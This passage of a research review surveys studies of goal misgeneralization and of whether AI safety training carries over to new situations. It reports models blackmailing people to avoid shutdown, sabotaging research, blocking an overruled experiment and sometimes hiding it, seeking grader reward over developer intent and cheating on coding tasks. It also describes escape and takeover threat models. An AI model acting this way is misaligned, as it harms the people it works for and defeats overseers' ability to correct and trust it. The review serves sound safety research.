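Here V is a policy's expected total reward under the intended goal, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the intended one. It is distinguishing by C if some policy that is best for the rival goal has regret greater than C. The danger arises when distinguishing levels make up a tiny share α of training but a large share β of deployment.

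Suppose that an agent pursuing the rival goal loses 1 unit of reward in each distinguishing case and nothing elsewhere. If such cases make up 0.1% of training and 90% of deployment, the average loss is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 in training and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in deployment. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it can produce any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best. An agent that always pursues the rival goal is well within that margin in training, but its average loss is 900 times as large in deployment.

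Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and α is no larger than the tolerance of training, then at least one policy that training would accept pursues the rival goal in deployment and falls short there by more than β × C. This shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely training is to produce such a policy.

The proposed remedy is to train against the worst case rather than the average. An adversary selects the levels on which the agent has the highest regret, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. In the example, the adversary would fill training with cases that distinguish the two goals, so an agent pursuing the rival goal would lose an average of 1 instead of 0.001. An agent trained to within 0.01 of the ideal could lose at most 0.01 on any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture it meets in deployment.

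They then tested ordinary reinforcement learning, which samples levels from a fixed mixture, in three mazes. The table shows roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels before the agent learned the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
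| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Training against an adversary usually needed fewer of these levels than ordinary training. With cheese in the corner, every adversarial version worked at a 1% share, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is feasible in a small maze and probably not in office work. A more realistic version estimated that score from the best one seen so far. In the keys and chests maze, these estimates were so misleading that ordinary training did better.

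The method also needs a way to produce distinguishing levels. When the original mixture had none, the adversary could not find any unless it could edit levels in ways that created them. The researchers assume, too, that the reward is correct on these levels, which is easy to ensure when the goal is cheese. For an agent that handles customer complaints, someone has to notice when honesty and pleasing the customer require different replies, and know the honest answer.

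The share of distinguishing examples needed varies too much to give a general rule. In CoinRun 2% was enough, while two of the mazes needed about 10%. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, 2% of the fine-tuning examples overturned a language model's preference for fair rules. Language models may therefore need few distinguishing examples, but that would also make a few wrong ones more dangerous.

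### Goals that behaviour in training leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result for the extreme case where no training situation distinguishes the intended goal from a rival. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both lead to the same set of best policies in every training situation. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a rival goal that calls for very different behaviour elsewhere. If the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that keeps its skills but pursues the rival goal outside training.

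The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions and depends mostly on the second. Real training does not treat all successful agents alike, as Belrose and Pope stressed in their reply to the counting argument. The result also shows only what training may produce, so the chance of failure could be very small. It does rule out a guarantee based on good behaviour in training alone.

The paper also applies its argument to honesty. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer whose labels all happen to be correct. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

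The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that performs optimally will then predict the engineer instead of answering honestly. The training data does include cases that distinguish these two goals, but those cases reward the wrong one. Adding hard cases to safety training could therefore backfire if the people labelling them make predictable mistakes.

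When training leaves open which goal an agent learns, the outcome depends partly on what the agent learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models came to hold different values, as did the models in the shipping experiment.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this more systematically in mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a different object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object in each pair it went to.

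The preferences were surprisingly orderly. A single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of held-out pairs. An agent still favoured features of its first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

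Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and it worked on kinds of training they had not used to fit it. This is encouraging because it suggests that goals in ambiguous situations follow learnable rules, though the rules may not be simple. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line.

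*Deep Value Benchmark* runs a similar test on language models. Its examples always pair a deep value with a superficial preference, and it then separates the two to see which one a model has picked up on. All nine of the widely used models tested tended to follow the superficial preference. When told to follow the deep value, they did so somewhat more often, but still less often than chance, and larger models were not reliably better. The test measures what a model infers from examples, which may differ from what it pursues as an agent. But it does show that general knowledge of human values is not enough to resolve an ambiguity correctly.

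### The dispute over what generalizes further

The maze experiments bear on an older disagreement about whether an AI's capabilities or its alignment will extend further beyond its training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that capabilities will. He expects that at some point an AI will become good at fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour will not extend as far. He calls this the sharp left turn.

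Soares's main analogy is human evolution, as in the birth control example. Humans became clever enough to understand that natural selection favours leaving more descendants, but they did not adopt this as their goal. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games to follow instructions, accept shutdown and give good answers to moral questions. The training seems to work until the AI's abilities increase sharply, and then it starts to resist being shut down.

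The analogy rests on the argument that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, because these lessons share a simple logical structure. Training therefore pulls an AI strongly toward competence. But a competent AI could pursue many different goals, and nothing pulls it equally strongly toward the ones its developers want. Worse, it has reasons to remove habits that get in its way, such as accepting shutdown. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that the preference for simple solutions that helps a network stay competent in new situations does much less to keep it aligned.

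Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse. His reasons are mostly about how much easier it is to judge an outcome than to bring it about:

- Reward models are often small additions to a much larger model, and nobody has had to put serious effort into training them.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and usually do fine, whereas acting well under uncertainty takes more skill.
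- Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can achieve it.

Since people write about values constantly, Millidge thinks a model learns them almost for free in pretraining.

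Soares and Millidge are partly talking about different things. Millidge's arguments are about a system's ability to judge outcomes, while Soares expects AIs to answer moral questions well but doesn't consider this much evidence about what they will do. Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts on learned habits. He also warns that an agent optimizing hard against a reward model may find flaws in it.

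CoinRun is a small but awkward case for Millidge because the critic, whose job was to judge situations, misjudged them. It had learned from the same ambiguous levels as the rest of the agent, so its judgements were no better. The agent then walked through the wall that the critic rated most highly, so its actions didn't match the critic's judgements either. In Millidge's favour, the CoinRun critic had no pretraining, while a reward model built on a language model starts with much broader knowledge.

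Soares's analogy has weaknesses too. A commenter on his post pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while some AI systems learn a model of the world and a reward function separately and plan with both. Such a system can test its plans against the reward function in situations it has never met, so its alignment should generalize better, though the commenter did not think this solves the problem. Soares also concedes that his view is inconvenient because he expects little further warning before the turn. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and is mostly pessimistic.

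### The gap between skill coverage and safety coverage

If skills and good behaviour both depend on what training covered, as domain contamination suggests, neither has a general advantage. Goals are then most likely to go wrong where skills still work in situations that skill training covered and safety training did not. CoinRun also implies that covering these situations is not enough, because safety training must include cases where behaving well and pursuing some other goal lead to different actions.

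Millidge and Soares can then both be right, but about different training data. Pretraining may give a model moral judgement that generalizes very widely, as Millidge says. But when developers use reinforcement learning to make an agent better at long coding tasks, they extend its skills without necessarily extending its training to behave ethically. The result could look like a small version of Soares's "sharp left turn".

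The failures with tools and robot arms described earlier fit this pattern, but they are milder than the one in CoinRun. A model that makes an unauthorized transfer at a user's request is still doing what the user asked, but it has lost a limit on how it does so. A closer match to CoinRun would be a model that learns a different goal while it learns its skills. The best evidence that this happens comes from OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

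Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of the reasoning model o3 saved at successive points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They asked whether the model was learning to do what its developers wanted or what its grader, the system that scores its work, would reward. The two normally match, so the team created cases where they differ.

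The researchers trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents with opposite contents. One copy learned that graders reward a coding style such as list comprehensions (a compact alternative to loops in Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used the compact style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that ignored the grader would have a gap of about zero or below.

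The gap grew from the early to the late versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small throughout. Honesty also came to depend more on what the model believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. That belief affected whether the late version kept its promise much more than it had for the early version.

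The measurement seems sound. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model to exploit flaws in scoring, and the gap for that model was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, showed a much smaller change.

In this run, the training for skill seems to have taught the model something about goals as well, so a gap in safety training may not simply leave a model's existing values in place while its skills grow. More safety data might not easily remove what the model learned, because pleasing the grader earns full reward in every case that the grader scores. Adversarial training of the kind Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose would have the same difficulty. It looks for levels where the agent earns less reward than it could, and if a grader supplies the reward, there are no such levels for an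 agent that only wants to please the grader.

This is limited evidence about the models people use, because the run deliberately left out safety training, o3 dates from 2025, and the documents gave the model beliefs about graders that it might not otherwise hold. Other developers have reported related signs. For example, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. None of these studies compares how widely skill training and safety training generalize in the same model. A direct test would train a single agent on skills in several domains, give it safety training in only some of them, and use distinguishing cases to see which goal it pursues in the rest.

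## Does wider safety training carry over to situations it left out?

Anthropic found that although its Claude 4 models could work as agents, reading email and calling tools, nearly all of the data meant to make them behave well consisted of chat conversations without tools. In a test with a fictional scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes tried blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account for general readers, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

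*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, describes how the company tried to close the gap. The experiments varied the training data and kept the tests the same, so their results are directly relevant to whether safety training carries over.

### What went wrong in Claude 4

The team considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have generalized badly, or safety training might not have reached such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues now think the third is largely responsible. On their account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might.

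In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, it did so significantly more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude. Safety training therefore seems to have tied some good behaviour to the Claude character in particular, and the model expected worse behaviour from other AIs.

The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. When the team ran a small version of post-training on a smaller model, misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off. If safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. But the run focused on alignment data, so it provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills contributed. Højmark and colleagues found that training for skills alone made o3 more responsive to its grader, which is a reason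 to keep that explanation open.

### Near-copies of the test

The team measured progress with three honeypot evaluations, staged tests that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. The tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The experimental models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data, but that data presumably included plenty of fiction about scheming machines.

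The team first tried training on situations like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically (some 30 million tokens) and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. This should have worked much better if all that mattered was whether training covered the situation.

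The researchers then changed how the assistant explained itself. They generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be transparent and oppose deception, then deleted the instruction before training. The assistant declined in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it also reasoned about its ethical obligations. In one original transcript, an assistant that inspects damaged boats considers a rival system's safety flaws and its own goals, then rules out sabotage in two sentences. In a new one, an assistant explains that altering performance data would falsify records and that it should challenge an unfair measure through proper channels.

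Training on the new responses cut misalignment to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that refusals with explanations survived later training better than stock refusals. Both results suggest that a model learns more from an example that includes the reason for an action.

### Advice to people in a dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test may teach a model to pass the test and little else. The team therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps immediately, but says that the people who run the grid should set the limit. The assistant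 has no tools to misuse and faces no threat to itself.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misalignment on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant also gives ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

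Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the best test-like data, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on the advice data also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from that training.

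The content of the answers had a large effect. To make the dataset, Claude drafted and then revised each user message. It then answered with the relevant part of its constitution in view, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without the message revision, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the answer rewriting, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

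Training on advice about dilemmas did almost nothing until the answers were very good. Even the unrewritten answers came from a model told to follow the constitution, and a similar instruction had been enough to bring the rate down to 3% with test-like data. Training may therefore need better answers when the data is unlike the test. The rewriting may have added reasons, corrected bad advice or made the answers more consistent, but the experiment doesn't show which.

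### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations the model was falling back on, using midtraining on two kinds of text. One resembled blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss Claude's constitution. The other was fiction about AIs that behave well, with narration of the characters' thoughts. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests.

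In a first trial, training on only 14 million tokens of stories, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, significantly reduced misalignment. The team later added about 12,000 stories to its constitution documents. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in difficult but ordinary conversations. The stories cut the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. The researchers aren't sure whether the stories' psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

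After training on a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it was still falling as the team increased the collection to about 350 million tokens. The drop is impressive because the documents were so unlike the test, though a 19% rate would be alarming in a deployed product.

A model might memorize a constitution without acting on it. The team found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, but larger training collections would improve both recall and behaviour whether or not one caused the other. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests incomplete learning. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

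Finally, the team took four versions of a small model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and gave them reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better afterwards. This shows that the benefit survives more safety training, but not that it survives long training on coding or mathematics, which is the harder test.

### How far the training was from the test

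Both the cause of the problem and an experiment with tools support the coverage argument. The team started from existing safety exercises in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. They kept the requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful and the model never had to act by itself, but scores on the honeypot evaluations still improved faster, by a small but significant margin. Gupta and colleagues had found that the presence of tools can weaken a model's internal refusal signal, so practice at refusing when tools are available might help. But the system prompts changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

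The remedies are evidence against a simple version of the argument. Training on thousands of near-copies of the test did little when the responses lacked reasons, while training on a much smaller set of quite different conversations nearly eliminated the misconduct. A developer who only counted the situations in the data would have wrongly expected the near-copies to work better.

The advice data was closer to the test than it looks. To create it, the team started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. In each dilemma, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The test changed the format and the decision-maker, but the moral problem was almost the same. In terms of the image experiments, this is closer to a familiar object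 in an unfamiliar style than to an unfamiliar object. The result is strong evidence that good conduct can carry over from giving advice to taking action, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to moral problems that training never raised.

The researchers also compared many datasets on the same three tests, which favours datasets that happen to suit those tests. The broader alignment assessment is a partial check on this. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluations cover a finite set of failures and cannot rule out harmful autonomous action in other situations. They also do not fully understand why the methods work. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models.

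*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later looked for such failures by putting recent models in a new fictional scenario. In it, a research agent has objected to an experiment on another model, and its team has overruled it. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, and always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11.

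Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the older blackmail test, but that did not ensure that a model would stay within its authority in this scenario. Claude's openness about its interventions seems to have held up better, but most models from other developers were also open about theirs, so Anthropic's training may not be the reason. The numbers are also rough, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and developed this one partly against Opus 4.5.

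### Why OpenAI's documents did less

Anthropic's success with documents seems inconsistent with OpenAI's study of midtraining, in which documents about well-behaved AIs did not significantly change results on agentic tests on average. The two studies differed in almost every part of their design.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Varied discussions of Claude's constitution, plus stories about well-behaved AIs | Fictional scenarios in which an AI faces a choice and takes the good option |
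| Largest amount | About 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | General chat and agentic examples with some safety data; in one experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training |
| Agentic tests | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime | Covert rule-breaking, cheating on impossible coding tasks |

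OpenAI suggested that it used too little text, but that is an unlikely explanation because Anthropic saw large gains with a similar amount. The models were different, though, and one might need more text than the other.

The documents' content is a better candidate explanation. OpenAI's documents showed an AI making the right choice and explained why it avoided the alternative, but they all came from one family of scenarios. Anthropic's documents described a particular character in many formats and applied its values to many subjects. If models generalize through the characters they learn, a detailed description of the assistant should help more than thousands of short scenes about assorted fictional AIs. This is conjecture, because neither study varied the content while holding the rest fixed.

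Later safety training may matter as much. OpenAI's models had none after the documents, whereas Anthropic's had at least a little. Documents might teach a model what good conduct is, but the model might act on it only once some examples connect it to the assistant's own behaviour. That would explain why documents alone did so little at OpenAI, though Anthropic's generic fine-tuning contained only a small amount of safety data.

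The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference too. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating, and OpenAI's coding tests measured cheating. On blackmail, the one scenario both companies used, OpenAI's documents about aligned AIs did help.

OpenAI's documents about *misaligned* AIs also helped there, though, which fits its suggestion that any text about alignment makes the subject more salient to a model. Anthropic compared its documents with a baseline trained without them, so the drop from 65% to 19% could include some of this effect. A fair comparison would train models on each company's documents, follow that with each kind of later training, and run the same tests at the end.

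Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI got broad gains by rewarding good traits directly in post-training conversations. The OpenAI attempt that failed used a particular set of documents with no safety training afterwards. These results therefore don't show that laboratories disagree about whether good behaviour can spread.

### Documents followed by examples

In their work on Model Spec Midtraining, Li and colleagues tested training a model on synthetic discussions of its model spec, then fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour. A model spec, much like a constitution, describes how a developer wants its model to behave.

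In the simplest demonstration, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had identical fine-tuning on conversations that favoured some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been given a spec that attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable things, and the other a spec that attributed them to a preference for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

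The team then used a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations, but the test was the agentic scenario in which a company's email assistant learns it will be replaced. Combining the documents with fine-tuning cut misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

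The documents helped most when examples were scarce, and with them Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions came close to zero misalignment. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out whether the advantage lasts under heavy reasoning training.

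They also tested whether a spec works better when it gives reasons. With a spec of five bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify breaking it. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with extra detailed rules, and 2% with explanations of the values behind the rules. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, though more detailed rules helped too.

### Tests outside the big laboratories

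The outside evidence is more mixed. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, documents determined a model's motive until a few conflicting examples changed it.

A second experiment by the same researchers used "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language. The midtraining documents described its odd rules, such as ending each line with two semicolons. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four rules and left out four others. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the four left-out rules *less*. This result concerns coding habits rather than values, and it may have a simple cause, such as the examples teaching the models to write ordinary Python apart from the four rules shown. Still, it suggests that partial demonstrations can weaken what the documents taught. In the image experiments, partial exposure to a style also sometimes taught a false rule about it.

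Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closest to copying Anthropic's full recipe. One of the three works at Anthropic, and the other two are at MATS, a research training programme. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, three stages of character training: documents about a constitution, example conversations, and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the constitution. The constitution had five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, and two arbitrary preferences, for listed cheeses and for America, which made it easy to measure whether training had worked.

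The model adopted the preferences and gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests, but it did no better on the agentic misalignment test. It took harmful actions somewhat more often than before under two of the three versions of the constitution, and about as often under the third. Li and colleagues may have got a different result because their specs were about self-preservation, which is also the temptation in the test. If so, the training has to cover the relevant moral problem, though it can do so in a different format. This remains a guess, because the model, the amount of data and the quality of the answers also differed.

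The three versions of the constitution differed mainly in the reason they gave for the rules, and this had little effect on honesty, misalignment or resistance to later training. One version gave no reason, another appealed to the constitution's own authority, and the third based the rule against harm on America's need for trustworthy AI. These reasons are poorer than the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's advice data, so the result doesn't refute the claim that good reasons help. It does suggest that giving just any reason for a rule isn't enough.

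Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found a more favourable result in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained small add-on modules for a language model on synthetic text consistent with a constitution. The text contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), yet the modules made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, particularly long ones spread over several turns. Turning up a module's strength also made the model less willing to help with harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from general caution.

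### Herd's proposal to broaden training

If training has to cover the right problems, developers could try to cover more of them. Seth Herd proposes this in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. He thinks it is too crude to divide tests into those that match the training data and those that don't, and he pictures the training data as an island.

Herd's example is a network that learns to recognise forks from examples with three tines and five. A fork with four tines is like a lake on the island, a gap with training data all around it. A fork with two or six tines is in a bay, because it resembles the training data in most respects but falls outside its range in one. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea. Herd considers a chatbot that ends up running the world to be roughly as far from its training data.

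The blackmail test after advice training seems to fall in a gap between situations that training covered. Claude had practised using tools and had discussed whether to evade oversight, but it had not faced both together with its own survival at stake. The good result is therefore encouraging about such gaps, but it is weaker evidence about situations far from anything in training. Safe behaviour does not always carry over even to gaps between trained situations, as the failures on left-out rules show.

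Herd recommends adding kinds of decisions that current training barely covers. For example, a user might argue persuasively that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The model might conclude from an argument that its goal isn't what its developers told it. Or it might realise that it could steer people into running the world in ways that most of them would prefer. Herd also recommends varying details that shouldn't matter, such as setting, length and wording, so that the model learns to ignore them. He expects a small proportion of such examples to help, which would keep the cost low.

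Anthropic's results support part of this. Varying the system prompts and adding unneeded tools, which is the second kind of broadening, helped. The advice data resembles the first kind, but the 19% result for unrewritten answers implies that wide coverage with mediocre answers might barely help. Someone also has to decide the right answers to Herd's hardest cases, and thoughtful people disagree about some of them.

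Herd's main worry is that broad training could amount to a lie. For example, developers could train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason very well, then add a final stage that teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Herd expects a strong reasoner to eventually realize that this conclusion conflicts with everything else it learned. Real training is less extreme, but developers do reward models for several things at once, including user engagement and success on hard tasks. He admits that nobody knows what it means for such a system to have a "true goal", so it is unclear whether there would be a truth to discover. Where the arguments about its goals are evenly balanced, he thinks explicit training could legitimately decide the question.

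Khursheed and colleagues provide some evidence on the conflict, because they went on to reward their character-trained models for breaking the models' own rules. In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Within 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b went from giving harmful answers to 8% of new disguised requests to giving them to 82%. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and they caught up after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but they still reached 65%. In a second experiment, the character-trained models also learned to cheat when trained on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating, although they still cheated less than the original model on a quite different set of writing tasks.

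Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. They did not decide that they had been mistaken about their goals, which is what Herd fears from a stronger reasoner. Reminding them of the constitution didn't bring the refusals back. The model was small and the rewards were deliberately bad, but the two stages of training conflicted much as Herd describes, and the later one largely overrode the earlier. Broader safety training may therefore do little good if the rewards for skill keep reinforcing the opposite behaviour.

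## Situations that no training set can contain

Developers can add a situation to safety training only if someone can think of it, construct it and say what the right response would be. This just takes effort for most situations, but it may be impossible for a few, including those where a mistake would do the most harm. How far data can help depends on what is new about the situation.

### Four kinds of novelty

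A new surface style changes how an input looks but not its content. Sketches were a new style for some versions of CLIP, and Slovak requests may have been one for Olmo's safety training. Once someone notices that a style is missing, developers can add examples of it to the training data, and the multilingual experiments suggest that a model often doesn't need examples of every style.

A new combination puts familiar parts together for the first time. For example, an agent managing a pharmacy's stock in Georgian might learn that its user is falsifying records. Developers can easily add any one combination to the training set, but they can't add them all, because just 60 languages, 50 kinds of job, 20 kinds of tool and 30 temptations make 1.8 million. They have to train on a sample and rely on the model to fill the gaps. Image models did this fairly well for sketches and hardly at all for doodles.

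Some future AIs will have options that no human has had, such as coordinating thousands of copies of themselves, so nobody has written from experience about how to behave well in that position. Developers can invent examples, but they have to guess what the situation will be like and what good conduct in it would be. Other data is missing for more ordinary reasons. As Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), nobody can now show an AI a world in which someone has really cured cancer, and tasks that last many months yield too few examples for training.

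Developers can't safely give an AI in training a real chance to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down, because an AI that took the chance might leave nobody able to correct it. Training data can still cover the subject, since the web is full of stories about escaping machines and developers can write thousands of exercises about it.

### Why nobody can rehearse a real escape

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*. Yudkowsky works at MIRI, as Soares does. In outline:

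1. Training lets a model act, judges what it did and adjusts it.
2. If a misaligned AI is able to overpower the people in charge, one failure could kill them, and nobody could then adjust it.
3. So training has to take place in conditions where even a misaligned AI could do no such harm.
4. Sooner or later, people will use a powerful AI in conditions where it could.
5. So its good behaviour has to carry over from the safe conditions to the dangerous ones, and it has to do so the first time.

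Someone might reject step 4 and propose using only AIs too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replies that such a system would also be too weak to stop another company from building a dangerous one.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than the essay's title suggests. It is that nobody can check how an AI behaves in the dangerous case by trying it out, and the AI might still behave perfectly well. Yudkowsky has further reasons for expecting failure. A more intelligent system has more options, so a problem may first appear, or return after a fix, once the system is intelligent enough for it to be dangerous. He also expects that rapid gains in ability will break many safeguards at about the same time. His evidence for this is mostly the analogy with evolution and birth control that Soares also uses, so it depends largely on how well that analogy holds.

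He considers producing the problems early, in a laboratory, and solving them there. This would work if researchers foresaw every problem that mattered, managed to create each one in advance, and found solutions that still held in the real case, but he thinks that is unlikely. He expects that training a weak model against a toy version of escape would produce local patches that break in a far more capable system "thinking very different thoughts". Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. Its advice data nearly eliminated blackmail in a test quite unlike the training, yet several later Claude models exceeded their authority in a new scenario. None of these models was capable enough to test his prediction.

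Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and is less pessimistic. He defines a dangerous input as a situation in which an AI that chose to disempower humanity would have a non-trivial chance of success. An AI doesn't have to behave well on every such input, only on those it encounters. People sometimes get a new situation right the first time. You can be confident that a close friend wouldn't shoot you if you handed him a gun, although he has never had the opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt.

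He then lists what makes AI harder than these examples. People may be unable to judge superhuman work even in safe conditions, and when they can judge it, they often still fail to get the behaviour they want. They have limited access to data and poor insight into what happens inside the model. The AI may also be trying to mislead them. As AIs become more capable, there are also fewer safe conditions for studying them, because a sufficiently skilled manipulator is dangerous in any long conversation.

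An AI with no intention to deceive could still fail. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith gave three examples. Power might corrupt it, as it corrupts people who sincerely believed they would never abuse it. Its restraint might depend on an incidental detail, like that of a thief who won't break a physical lock but will break an electronic one. Or it might be restrained by a mistaken belief, comparable to the fear that God will punish it, and lose that restraint when it learns more.

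### If the simulation is unconvincing

Developers could try to get around the problem by staging the dangerous situation so well that the AI believes it is real. Carlsmith calls this a fake rogue option and says that, if it worked in full generality, it would go a long way towards solving the whole problem. Developers could watch the AI decline to take over, or catch it trying, without putting anyone at risk.

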